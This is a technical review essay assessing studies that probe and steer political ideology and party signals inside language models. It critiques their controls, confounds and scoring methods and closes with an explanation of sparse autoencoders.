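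The paper's other checks also leave open whether the probe captures anything beyond party. Kim and colleagues report that the best Llama-2 probe explains 82% of the variance in scores but only 61% when they cube each score, which suggests that the activations follow the original scale. But party alone would produce a similar drop. If the party averages were −0.4 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.15 within each party, party would explain 90% of the variance in the scores and about 55% in their cubes.

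They also tried to predict sin(10y), a label that rises and falls several times between −1 and 1, and considered the attempt a failure because the best heads reached only about 0.55. Party can explain much of that 0.55 too, since a score of −0.4 becomes 0.76 and a score of 0.5 becomes −0.96.

### Memorised scores and familiar names

The prompts contain little more than a name, and DW-NOMINATE scores are available online, so the models may have memorised the scores. Testing on new lawmakers does not rule this out, because the models could have memorised those lawmakers' scores too.

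The news outlets in the last row of the table are a better test. Kim and colleagues took 400 popular outlets with slant ratings from Ad Fontes Media, whose politically balanced panels of analysts rate individual articles. They gave the models prompts such as "Fox News reported that" and applied the probes trained on lawmakers without further training. Outlets have no voting record, so memorised DW-NOMINATE scores cannot easily explain the correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. Party explains them more easily, because people often link Fox News with Republicans.

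Results are weaker outside the United States, where the Llama-2 probes' predictions for 411 parties correlated at 0.531 with left–right scores based on party manifestos. The correlation was above 0.84 in New Zealand, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom and negative in some other countries, but these national figures must be noisy because each country contributes only a few parties.

The direction also seems to apply to pictures. *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, a master's thesis by Zhang (2026), fitted probes to text and then used them on the image activations of Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts pictures. The scores correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.54 for 550 official portraits and, when averaged by member, at 0.58 for 1,367 images that members of Congress had posted on Twitter. Zhang notes that the model may recognise some of the faces. It may also respond to age,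 sex or race, which differ on average between the parties in Congress.

To test how much a name contributes by itself, Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, asked three models to reverse the letters in the lawmakers' names, a task unrelated to politics. Probes on the activations still predicted DW-NOMINATE scores at 0.68 to 0.77. Asking for a political statement raised this to between 0.83 and 0.88.

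The letter-reversal figures are close to the 0.75 that a probe would score from party alone. This suggests that the models link a familiar name to a party whatever the task, and that a political request brings out some finer detail. But a probe that sometimes got the party wrong and partly captured the order within parties could also score 0.75. The within-party figures would again help to tell these explanations apart.

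### Congress and the European Parliament

Nourji mainly wanted to know whether the same method works outside the United States. The comparison used 695 members of the European Parliament from 15 countries who served between 1999 and 2004. Their left–right scores come from Hix, Noury and Roland, three political scientists who applied the NOMINATE method to the Parliament's votes. Nourji fitted new probes for these members instead of reusing the American ones.

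| Best head's rank correlation | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, 2019–2021 | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| Three Congresses, 1999–2005 | 0.828–0.839 | 0.866–0.874 | 0.798–0.813 |
| US names, letter reversal | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |
| European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |

The second row rules out the simplest explanation for the gap, that the training data contains too little about politicians from twenty years ago. Nourji suggests several others: English text mentions most European members less often than US lawmakers, much of the text about them is in other languages, and the European left–right axis may not match the American one. The study cannot separate the effects of these factors. More multilingual training may have helped Llama-3.1, but Qwen-2.5 also covers many languages and did much worse.

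Party probably explains part of the gap as well. American reporters routinely put a D or an R after a politician's name, and that letter alone would score 0.75 on this measure. Few texts label members of the European Parliament so consistently. By the formula above, the American results imply within-party correlations of roughly 0.42, 0.52 and 0.33 for the three models, no higher than the European totals. But the European totals include differences between political groups, so a fair comparison would use correlations within those groups.

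Nourji also ranked all the heads by how well they predict each set of scores. The American and European rankings correlated with each other at 0.85 to 0.92, while each correlated with the letter-reversal ranking at 0.48 to 0.62. Nourji cautiously concludes that the models use a partly shared structure to represent political ideology in the two legislatures.

The wording of the prompts may explain some of this similarity. The American and European prompts are nearly identical ("Generate a statement by … , a politician in …"), while the letter-reversal prompt is quite different. Some heads may be good at carrying any fact about a named person to the end of that sentence. Predicting something non-political from the same prompts, such as each politician's year of birth, would show whether the same heads predict it best.

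### Party in 190,491 tweets

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, avoided the dependence on names by using 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023, each labeled with its author's party. Tam ran the tweets through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, recorded the residual stream at each tweet's last token (a vector of 4,096 numbers), and fitted a logistic regression probe at every layer. Because the label is party, the probe tests for party and provides little evidence about ideology.

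Tam reports the results as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen Republican tweet gets a more Republican score than a randomly chosen Democratic one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.53 to 0.70 in layers 0 to 4, rose to 0.89 by layer 13, passed 0.92 at layer 14 and ended at about 0.945 in the last layer. From layer 14 on, probes fitted to different parts of the data pointed in nearly the same direction.

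Tam chose layer 18 for further experiments and reports two figures for it. Projecting the tweets onto the learned direction gives the headline figure of 0.945. Cross-validation, which tests each probe on tweets it was not fitted to, gives 0.935. The cross-validated figure is the better estimate of how the probe would do on new tweets, and the follow-up study *The Neutral Mask* (2026) also reports it.

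When Tam showed the model tweets and asked it directly for each author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time. Tam takes the gap as a sign that the model encodes much more about party than its answers show, but some of the gap comes from comparing an AUC with an accuracy.

Tam points out that many tweets contain no partisan clue, such as Rand Paul's yearly "Happy Festivus". Suppose 36% of tweets are like this and the rest are perfectly clear. An ideal classifier would guess on the 36% and get half of them wrong, so its accuracy would be 82%. The AUC would fall much less, because comparing two tweets requires a guess only when neither has a clue. That happens in 0.36² or 13% of pairs, and half of those guesses would be wrong, so the AUC would be 0.935. On these assumptions, a classifier with the probe's AUC would have an accuracy of about 82%, so the gap to explain is between 82% and 64%.

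Tam may be right that the model fails to use what it encodes when it picks an answer. The model may also be biased towards one answer. A model that ranked every tweet correctly but nearly always replied "Democrat" would have an AUC close to 1 and an accuracy near 50% if the parties tweeted equally often. A researcher could check for this bias by computing an AUC from the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers. The probe was also trained on more than 150,000 labelled tweets, while the model answered without any examples.

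### Why the difference of averages does so much worse

A simpler way to find a direction is to take the difference between the average activations of all Republican tweets and those of all Democratic tweets. At layer 18 this direction has an AUC of only 0.715. Tam concludes that the model's representation of partisanship has several dimensions.

The low figure does not show this, although it may be true. For example, suppose each tweet's activation consists of two numbers, (p + t, t), where p is 1 for a Republican tweet and −1 for a Democratic one, and t depends on the topic, is independent of party and averages zero. The average activations for the two parties are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference between them points along the first number. Scoring tweets by that number gives p + t, which varies with topic as well as party. If t is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.5,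 the AUC is 0.71. A trained probe can subtract the second number from the first, leaving p and giving an AUC of 1.

Even though party has a single dimension in this example, the difference of averages does badly because it ignores variation that the two parties share. A trained probe is clearly the better choice for detecting a concept, both here and in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Across eight open-weight models in that study, trained probes classified political statements with 92–96% accuracy, compared with 64–92% for the difference of averages.

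### Recognising authors and words

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Proxy Presumption* that scores computed from a model's representations of text tend to mix the concept of interest with topic, style and authorship. All three could affect the scores for Tam's tweets.

Authorship is perhaps the most serious problem. Congress has 535 voting seats, so the data contain about 350 tweets per seat. Tam used five-fold cross-validation but does not say whether all of a member's tweets went into the same fold. If they did not, a probe could predict party by recognising individual members from their home states, slogans and punctuation habits. Kim and colleagues' design avoids this because each lawmaker appears only once.

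The control task is the standard check for this kind of memorisation. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that a probe can do well by memorising the identities of words, so researchers give each word a random label and test how well a probe can learn those labels. For Tam's data, the equivalent would be to assign every member of Congress to a random party and retrain the probe. An AUC near 0.5 would mean that the probe cannot exploit authorship, while an AUC of 0.8 would mean that much of the original 0.935 could come from authorship. Kim and colleagues' shuffled scores cannot serve this purpose, because a probe cannot predict a random score for a lawmaker absent from its training data.

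Vocabulary is the other obvious shortcut for a probe. Political scientists were estimating slant from word counts long before language models. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) still scores Reddit comments by words and phrases that liberal or conservative members of Congress favour in their speeches. If a tweet contains "death tax", a probe can identify its author as a Republican without using a deep representation of partisanship.

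Tam reads the weak results in the first few layers as a sign that those layers hold little beyond surface wording. These results don't rule out wording as the explanation for the probes' success in later layers, because the probes use only the activation at each tweet's last token, which in the earliest layers contains hardly any information about the words before it. A tweet could be full of partisan phrases and its last token would still look neutral in those layers. The right comparison is with a classifier that counts the words in the whole tweet. If that classifier also reached 0.93, the activations would have added almost nothing to the word counts.

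Li and colleagues suggest some remedies, including replacing names with placeholders and testing whether a measure adds anything to simpler ones. For lawmakers, the second remedy means testing whether a probe predicts DW-NOMINATE scores once party is known, which is again the within-party question. Researchers could test Tam's probe this way by averaging the scores of each member's tweets and checking whether the most conservative Republicans fall furthest along the direction.

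### One axis or several

A single direction in a model's activations suits DW-NOMINATE scores because American politics is largely one-dimensional. Kim and colleagues said in their conference talk that one dimension explains 83% of the variation in congressional votes. They expect a single axis to work less well in less polarised countries.

Some evidence points to an ordered scale within particular issues. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) reports that, in Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, left, centre and right texts on globalisation and on the economy fall roughly in that order along one dominant direction. A simple two-party code would not obviously predict this order, but the centre texts could lie in the middle because they are hard for the models to classify.

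Hu and colleagues argue that a single left–right axis mixes up different things. They point to France's National Front, which people call far right although it supports left-leaning economic policies. They therefore split ideology into four dimensions: equality against markets, global against national priorities, liberty against authority, and progress against tradition. They had GPT-4o write left and right statements on events from 970 news headlines, and fitted separate directions for each dimension.

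Hu and colleagues derived directions for political concepts in Llama3-8B by taking the main axis of variation between paired statements. In an early layer, the directions for economic equality (left) and civil authority (right) had a similarity of 0.85, where 1 means identical. By layer 28 the similarity was −0.17. They conclude that the model's early layers conflate the two concepts and its later layers separate them. They also found that a probe trained on a single left–right axis lost accuracy on new data, while four specialised probes largely kept their accuracy.

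The evidence for four separate dimensions is suggestive at best. The statements about equality concern taxes and banking, and those about authority concern guns and abortion, so the difference in topics could explain the difference in their directions. Some of the new data also come from the quiz that supplied the definitions of the four dimensions, so they are not fully independent. The most informative test is to apply the economic probe to statements about civil liberties. If it classifies them well, the model has a common left–right axis even if the fitted directions look different.

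*Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) replaces the axis with one probe per party, each trained to predict whether a statement belongs to that party. This suits countries with many parties, where two parties may agree on economics but little else. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) also doubts that one direction is enough, because changing it affected how models labelled biased statements but had little reliable effect on simulated votes.

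### Information that a model encodes but does not use

Even a perfect probe would not show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Researchers call information decodable if a probe can recover it. Decodable information may have no effect on the text, as in the earlier example of a party signal with zero weight on every word.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured this gap for a probe that detects whether a model treats a statement as true. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. They ranked the features for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct twice, first by how closely each lines up with the probe's direction and then by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists.

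They then removed sets of features and counted how often the answer changed. Removing 16 features that were on both lists changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing 16 features that were only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. On statements not used to choose the features, the results for shared and probe-only features were closer, at 12% and 8.5%. So the features a probe relies on most are a poor guide to what drives the answer, though better than random ones.

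A model can also use information that a probe can barely read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the activations at the objects' positions affected the count, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, a probe could read the count easily, but changing those activations had little effect. A weak probe result therefore doesn't rule out that the model uses the concept in that layer.

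Attention heads that predict political positions well can also have little effect on what a model writes. In Llama-2, one head in the 26th layer predicts lawmakers' scores at 0.84, almost as well as the best head in the model. Yet when Kim and colleagues altered the predictive heads from the 22nd layer onwards, the political slant of the model's essays hardly changed.

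## Changing a political concept inside a model to test what it does

Researchers can test whether a model uses party when it writes by changing the party signal in its activations and seeing whether the text changes. A probe cannot show this, because it only shows that party can be read from the activations. In the earlier example, where the party signal had zero weight on every word, the text would not change. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes such interventions as one of the most direct ways to tell whether a feature influences a model's output or is merely correlated with it.

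Researchers can move a model's political output in several ways, which differ in what they change and in the access they need.

| Method | What it changes | How long the change lasts | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text that the model reads | One conversation | Any API |
| Fine-tuning | The weights | Every later reply | The weights, or an API that offers fine-tuning |
| Steering | Activations, by adding a vector | One run | All activations, with the power to change them |
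| Ablation | Activations, by removing what lies along a direction | One run | All activations, with the power to change them |

Prompting and fine-tuning are poor tools for testing one internal signal. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) put a persona before a political questionnaire, sometimes as a bare label and sometimes as several sentences about economic and social principles. Either version changes many activations, so researchers cannot tell from the answers which change mattered. For fine-tuning, Zhang, Yang and colleagues report in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* that training a model on one political topic also shifts its stance on others. Steering and ablation change one direction and leave the rest of the activation unchanged, at least in the layer where the researcher intervenes.

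### Steering and ablation on one vector

Let h be an activation and d a direction of length 1. The projection h·d measures how far h lies along d. Steering adds a multiple of d, and ablation subtracts the projection:

steering: h′ = h + αd

ablation: h′ = h − (h·d)d

Suppose the activation h is (2, 1) and the direction d is (0.6, 0.8). The projection of h onto d is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Steering with α = 1.5 adds (0.9, 1.2), which gives (2.9, 2.2) and a projection of 3.5. Ablation subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8), which gives (0.8, −0.6) and a projection of 0. If d runs from Democratic to Republican, a positive α moves the activation toward Republican and a negative α toward Democratic.

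Steering tests whether later layers respond to the direction, and ablation tests whether the model's output depended on it. Even if ablation has no effect, the model may still use the concept, because it may also encode the same information along another direction.

A projection of zero is also not always neutral. Suppose Democratic texts have an average projection of 1 and Republican texts 3. The midpoint is 2, but ablation sets the projection to 0, which is further to the Democratic side than the average Democratic text. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which steers models between languages, avoids this problem by setting the projection to its average value instead of zero.

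The best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best one for steering. In the earlier example of tweets with activations (p + t, t), where p is party and t depends on the topic, the trained probe's direction was (1, −1). Adding (1, −1) to an activation raises p by 2 but also lowers t by 1, so the text's subject may change as well as its party. Adding (2, 0), which lies along the difference between the two parties' averages, raises p by 2 and leaves t unchanged. Kim and colleagues steer with their probes' directions, as does Tam, so their interventions may change more than ideology or party.

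### Steering essays on nine issues

For steering, Kim and colleagues reused the probes they had trained on lawmakers' scores. For every token the model generated, they replaced the activation x at each chosen attention head with x + ασθ, where θ is the vector of the probe's weights, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations and α sets the strength. A positive α should make the text more conservative.

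The researchers asked Llama-2, Mistral and Vicuna for statements on nine issues, including abortion, gun control and free speech, and began each reply with "I believe that". For each model and issue, they tried seven intervention strengths, from −30 to 30, and six numbers of attention heads to change, from 16 to 96. This produced 3 × 9 × 7 × 6 = 1,134 statements. GPT-4o then rated the political slant of each statement on a seven-point scale.

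With 64 or more heads changed, steering strength correlated with the essays' rated slant at 0.61 in Llama-2, 0.40 in Mistral and 0.38 in Vicuna. Squaring these correlations suggests that strength accounts for about 37%, 16% and 15% of the variation in the ratings. The effect within a single issue could be larger, because essays on different issues may start from different positions, which would lower a correlation pooled across all nine issues. Steering worked in the expected direction on every issue, best on immigration and abortion and least well on free speech and trust in science.

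Steering a model toward conservative views can produce text that contradicts itself. Without steering, Llama-2 wrote in favour of same-sex marriage. At a strength of 20, it wrote that everyone should be able to marry a person of their choice regardless of gender, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman. At strengths beyond ±30, GPT-4o rated fewer than 40% of each of the three models' essays as coherent. At −50, Mistral's essay on abortion ended by repeating "or are not able to work".

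Kim and colleagues also tested two events that happened after Llama-2's training data ended, a nuclear energy law and the 2023 car workers' strike, and included a neutral summary of the facts in the prompt. The correlations were 0.48 and 0.47. With only 21 essays per event, these are barely statistically significant, but they are some evidence that the direction does more than retrieve memorised positions. The essay on the nuclear law supported it whether the model was steered left or right, but it said more about the environment when steered left and more about Russia and China when steered right.

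GPT-4o's ratings seem good enough for this purpose. Three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans rated 21 of the essays, and their average ratings agreed closely with GPT-4o's (an intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). All 21 essays came from Llama-2, the model that responded best to steering, so the check is less informative about the other two models.

Changing heads in layers 22–32 had hardly any effect, giving a correlation of −0.02, compared with 0.54 for layers 1–21. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found a similar pattern when steering Llama-3-8B along an agree–disagree direction, with the largest effect at layer 8 and a negligible one at layer 24. Late changes leave few layers to process them. Kim and colleagues may also have changed fewer heads in the late layers, since most of the predictive heads are in the middle of the model.

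### The missing control

Pushing a model along any direction disturbs it, so some of the change in the essays might have nothing to do with ideology. The usual control is to repeat the experiment with random directions of the same length. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found a clear difference. Its learned direction for whether an answer is correct had an effect of 9.1 percentage points across the range of steering strengths, compared with −0.8 points for a random direction and −0.3 for a direction at right angles to the learned one.

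Kim and colleagues report no such control for steering, since their shuffled scores were a control only for the probes. This is a gap, but disturbance alone is an unlikely explanation for their results. Disturbance should affect the text in much the same way whether α is positive or negative, but the essays moved left in one case and right in the other. A random direction could still produce a correlation by chance, but the correlation would be as likely to have the wrong sign as the right one, so all three models would show the right sign only one time in eight. Steering also failed in late layers, which suggests that not every disturbance produces the effect.

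Without the random-direction control, the size of the effect is hard to judge. If random directions often produced correlations of 0.3 or −0.3, Vicuna's 0.38 would be unimpressive, but Llama-2's 0.61 would still stand out.

### Steering party at layer 18

Tam steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the direction from the probe on congressional tweets. Tam chose layer 18 because the direction is stable by that point and enough layers remain for a change to affect the text. The model completed 150 sentence openings on contested subjects while Tam pushed its activations left or right by 15–30% of their length, or ablated the direction. The paper prints the completions for five openings, which the table below summarises.

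| Opening | Steered left | Steered right | Ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would | Supports it | Opposes it | Opposes it |
| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would | Supports it | Opposes it | Gives both sides |
| Repealing Obamacare would | Opposes repeal | Opposes repeal | Opposes repeal |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be | Opposes it | Calls it a Trump power grab, then defends its legality | Opposes it |
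| Bernie Sanders represents | Champion of the working class | "The radical left" | Neutral biography |

Steering clearly reverses the stance on Medicare and the minimum wage. In other cases Tam describes a change of register, in which the style and the authorities cited change but the content stays much the same. For example, both steered completions oppose repealing Obamacare, but the completion steered left quotes the Democrat Harry Reid and the one steered right cites medical associations.

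Many of the quotations appear to be invented. The model attributed an attack on Medicare for All, with a specific tax figure, to the Republican congressman Mo Brooks when steered right, and quoted Barack Obama calling court-packing a "grave threat" to democracy when steered left. Tam could not trace these statements to anything either man had said. But Tam does not print what the model wrote without any intervention, so it is unclear how much of this is due to steering. The ablated completion on court-packing also has an invented byline, so the model may make up sources for such openings anyway, and steering may mostly affect whose names it uses.

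Three of the ten steered completions took the side opposite to the one intended. One opposed repealing Obamacare when steered right, and the two on court-packing were roughly reversed, since expanding the court has mainly been a Democratic proposal. If steering had no effect and each completion were equally likely to land on either side, seven or more of the ten would land on the intended side about 17% of the time. Tam writes that the changes across all 150 openings were systematic and predictable, but gives no ratings or counts and did not try random directions. Blind ratings of all the completions would be much stronger evidence than five examples.

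The same problem appears in other steering research. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) calls inputs that move the wrong way "anti-steerable" and measures how common they are. Tam's way of setting the steering strength might also contribute. Tam's paper gives the push as a share of the activation's length, but also describes it as proportional to the activation's existing projection. Under the second description, α = 0.2 would move a projection of −2 to −2.4, so steering "right" would move left-leaning text further left.

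Ablation produced a neutral text about Sanders and a balanced one about the minimum wage, but the other three completions still took a side. Tam suggests that the model may lean left in ways that do not depend on this direction, that partisanship may occupy several dimensions, or that later layers may rebuild the signal. A general left lean does not fit the completions on Medicare and court-packing, which take positions more common among Republicans. Another possibility is that a projection of zero is not neutral in this model.

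Tam also steered the model on questions with no explicit political content. Asked where to move in the United States, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left and cities such as Oklahoma City and Tulsa when steered right. Tam found no political change in its advice on cars and home energy. This selectivity is some evidence that the direction carries political meaning, because a general disturbance would probably have affected those two topics too. The next section discusses a companion study, *The Neutral Mask*, which steers single features in the base and instruct models.

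### Political Compass answers in five languages

An essay can sound conservative without taking a conservative position, so it helps to test multiple-choice answers too. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B as it answered the Political Compass Test. The paper used the difference between the model's average activations on 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative English texts to change 256 of its 1,024 attention heads.

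In English, steering moved the model's position in the intended direction for all 11 wordings of the prompt. The same English vectors reportedly also shifted its position when it answered in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. But steering made many answers unusable. The table gives the average number of refused or irrelevant answers out of 62 at a steering strength of 25.

| Language | No steering | Steered conservative | Steered liberal |
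|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |

When the model was steered left in Turkish, more than half of its answers were useless. The remaining answers may cover an unrepresentative set of statements. If the scoring counts a useless answer as zero, a model's score will move towards the centre of the compass as it stops answering, which looks like a rightward shift if the model began on the left. The Slovenian results are therefore the best evidence that a direction found in English works in another language.

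*IDEEA* (2026) reports that an earlier steering method with fixed directions can make a model refuse to answer. It attributes part of the weakness of fixed directions to averaging over different kinds of input. Its method picks a direction for each input and also works for steering political slant. Gurgurov and colleagues' results might improve if each language had its own direction.

### Labelling bias, voting and rewriting

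If a direction represents ideology in general, it should affect other political tasks too. Zhang tested this by repeating Kim and colleagues' method with three models and three tasks. In the first task, GPT-4o mini wrote 240 statements in the style of 40 lawmakers on six topics, and the steered models had to classify each statement as leaning liberal or conservative.

Steering Llama-2 to the left made it label most of the statements conservative, and steering it to the right made it label most of them liberal. Zhang compares this to a change in point of view, since a moderate looks conservative from the far left. The next table gives the correlation between steering strength and the average label. A negative correlation means leftward steering produced more "conservative" labels.

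| Model | 8 heads changed | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

(The signs follow Zhang's own explanation. The scoring rule in the paper, +2 for liberal and −2 for conservative, would reverse them, but the individual labels for Llama-2 support the explanation.)

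These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because each comes from only seven averages and must exceed about 0.75 in size to be statistically significant. Even a correlation of −0.98 shows only that the labels changed consistently, not that they changed much. In Llama-3.1, the effect is mostly in the opposite direction, but it reverses when Zhang changes 32 heads. Zhang suggests that this model treats its own ideology and the bias it perceives as the same thing, which would explain the positive correlations but not the reversal.

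In the voting task, Zhang told the models to answer as a liberal or a conservative and asked whether they would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. With the liberal persona, the models chose Biden almost regardless of steering. With the conservative persona, steering to the right made Llama-2 more likely to choose Biden, moved Llama-3.1 towards Trump as expected, and had little effect on Qwen.

This might mean that vote choice depends on something other than the ideology direction, such as what the model associates with each candidate. In a later thesis, Zhang adds that the persona instruction may already have pushed the model so far that steering has little further effect. Training that rewards agreeable answers could also favour Biden. Recording the probability the model gives each candidate could reveal effects that the answers don't show, since a model that gives Biden 99% and one that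 gives him 70% will both usually answer "Biden".

The third task was to rewrite the 240 statements neutrally. When steered left, Llama-2 added phrases such as "systemic oppression" to a statement about transgender students. When steered right, it used more conservative wording but sometimes became incoherent. Overall, the direction clearly affects how Llama-2 describes and judges political text, but its effect on choices is unreliable and differs between models.

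### Steering to reduce bias

Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Towards Fairness*, tried to steer Mistral-7B and a DeepSeek model of similar size toward neutrality. They fitted steering vectors to pairs of opposing statements from the Political Compass and tested both single-layer vectors and a weighted average of vectors from five layers. The weighted average reduced bias on social issues by about 50% but barely changed bias on economic issues. Single-layer vectors reduced bias on economic issues by up to 30% but had almost no effect on social issues.

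These percentages depend on counting keywords. On social issues, words such as "equality" and "justice" count as progressive, and words such as "traditional" and "family values" count as conservative. The score is the difference between the two counts, divided by their sum. The sentence "Traditional family values should not decide who may marry" therefore gets the most conservative score possible, although it takes a liberal position. A reply with no keywords scores zero, so steering can appear to remove bias by changing a single word or by making the reply vaguer.

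Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that keywords can miss subtle bias, and they also scored Urdu replies with a separate program that classifies stance. They report that Mistral's economic score in Urdu fell from 2.5 to 0 and DeepSeek's rose from −1.0 to 0. These results are encouraging, but a score of 0 could come from a balanced answer or from one that avoids the question.

### Pushes outside the model's normal range

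The pushes in these experiments are large, which is a serious problem for studying how models normally work. Gurgurov and colleagues measure strength in standard deviations along the steering direction. In a sample with equal numbers of liberal and conservative texts, the averages of the two groups can be at most two standard deviations apart, so a push of strength 25 is at least 12.5 times the distance between them.

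Tam's pushes may also be large. If an activation with 4,096 entries were spread evenly over all its dimensions, about 1/64 of its length would lie along any one direction. A push of 15–30% of the length would be 10 to 19 times that, while the average Democratic and Republican tweets are only about two standard deviations apart. This is a rough guide, because real activations are not spread evenly.

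Large pushes can have effects that smaller ones would not. Suppose a unit in a later layer stays at zero until its input exceeds 5, and ordinary political text gives it inputs between −1 and 1. A push that raises its input by 10 would switch the unit on and might change the essay, even though the unit plays no part in ordinary political writing.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the probability that a steered activation exactly matches the activation from any real prompt is zero. This holds even if steering moves the activation by only a millionth of its length, which would almost never change a word of the output. How far a steered activation is from natural ones therefore matters more than whether it matches one exactly. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that pushing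 in a straight line takes outputs far from a model's natural behaviour, while following the curve along which its natural activations lie keeps outputs close to that behaviour.

A fairer test would change the model's activations only as much as a change in the prompt does. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) does this in one condition, rescaling the steering vector to the distance between the model's activations on two versions of a prompt. For ideology, a researcher could measure how far an instruction to write as a conservative shifts each head's activations, and then steer by that distance. Until someone does this, the political experiments show that later layers can respond to the directions, but they are weaker evidence that the models use them in ordinary writing. Kim and colleagues' results are more convincing than most because slant rose fairly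 steadily with steering strength, which we would not expect if a single threshold were responsible.

### Position or tone

Steering might change how a text sounds more than what it argues. Kim and colleagues found that leftward steering produced much longer essays on gun control and climate change. GPT-4o rated the writer's ideology, so it could have responded to vocabulary as well as position. Tam's direction comes from tweets labelled by their authors' party, so it may well represent who is speaking. This would explain why the left-steered completion on court-packing quoted a Democrat but gave him a view more common among Republicans.

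Tone cannot explain everything, because opposite conclusions about Medicare are a difference in position, and Gurgurov and colleagues' multiple-choice answers leave no room for style. Even if their model became more willing to agree or disagree with statements of any kind, that would not obviously move it left with one sign and right with the other. To separate position from tone in essays, researchers could have another model rewrite all the essays in the same plain style, then have raters judge only the policy each essay recommends.

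### Steering compared with prompting

A simple instruction can also make a model write like a conservative, even if the model is closed. In *Beyond the Surface*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) note that simple prompts can often shift a model's political answers, and they use how easily the answers shift as one measure of how deep the model's ideology goes. Kim and colleagues, Tam, and Gurgurov and colleagues do not report how their steering compares with an instruction.

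Research on other concepts suggests that neither steering nor prompting is always more effective. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which tested Llama 3.1 8B, steering scored 90.8 on personality traits and prompting scored 87.9. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. A general ideological leaning may be more like a personality trait, while writing as a particular senator is closer to imitating a public figure. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained steering methods to mimic the effects of prompts, and its best methods beat prompting on some models but not consistently.

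Prompting is probably the better method for someone who just wants conservative essays, but it can't show what a direction does because it doesn't isolate the direction. Researchers can, however, combine prompting with changes to the direction. Suppose an instruction to write as a conservative raises the projection on the ideology direction from 1 to 4. A researcher could keep the instruction in place and reset the projection to 1 at every token. If the essays lost half of their added conservatism, about half of the instruction's effect would depend on that direction. The reset would be no larger than the change the instruction produced, so the experiment would avoid the huge pushes described above.

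## What a partisan direction consists of and what alignment training does to it

Tam's partisan direction at layer 18 is a single vector fitted to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones. Such a vector may combine many narrower features, such as attacks on Joe Biden, mentions of voting rights or the use of numbered lists. Tam used a sparse autoencoder to split the direction into parts, then used them to compare Llama 3.1 8B before and after alignment training.

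### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

An individual number in an activation rarely corresponds to a single concept. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the concepts' directions have to overlap.

Three concepts can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A text that involves only the first concept, at strength 2, has the activation (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, and ignoring the negative ones gives the right answer. If a text involves the first two concepts at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are about 0.5, 0.5 and −1. This identifies the right concepts but halves their strength. If all three concepts are present at equal strength, they cancel out and the activation is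 (0, 0). Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are active at once. Superposition also makes the first coordinate hard to interpret, because its value depends on all three concepts.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the separate directions. Tam used the TopK type, which processes an activation h in three steps:

a = W(h − b) + c

z = a, with all but the 64 largest entries set to zero

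ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂₇₆₈d₃₂₇₆₈

Here h has 4,096 entries and z has 32,768, one for each feature in the dictionary. Each feature i has a direction dᵢ, and zᵢ measures how strongly the feature is active. The vector b, called the decoder bias, is the same for every text. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions so that ĥ is as close as possible to h. Because only 64 features can be active at a time, the network reconstructs h best if each feature captures something that recurs in the training texts.

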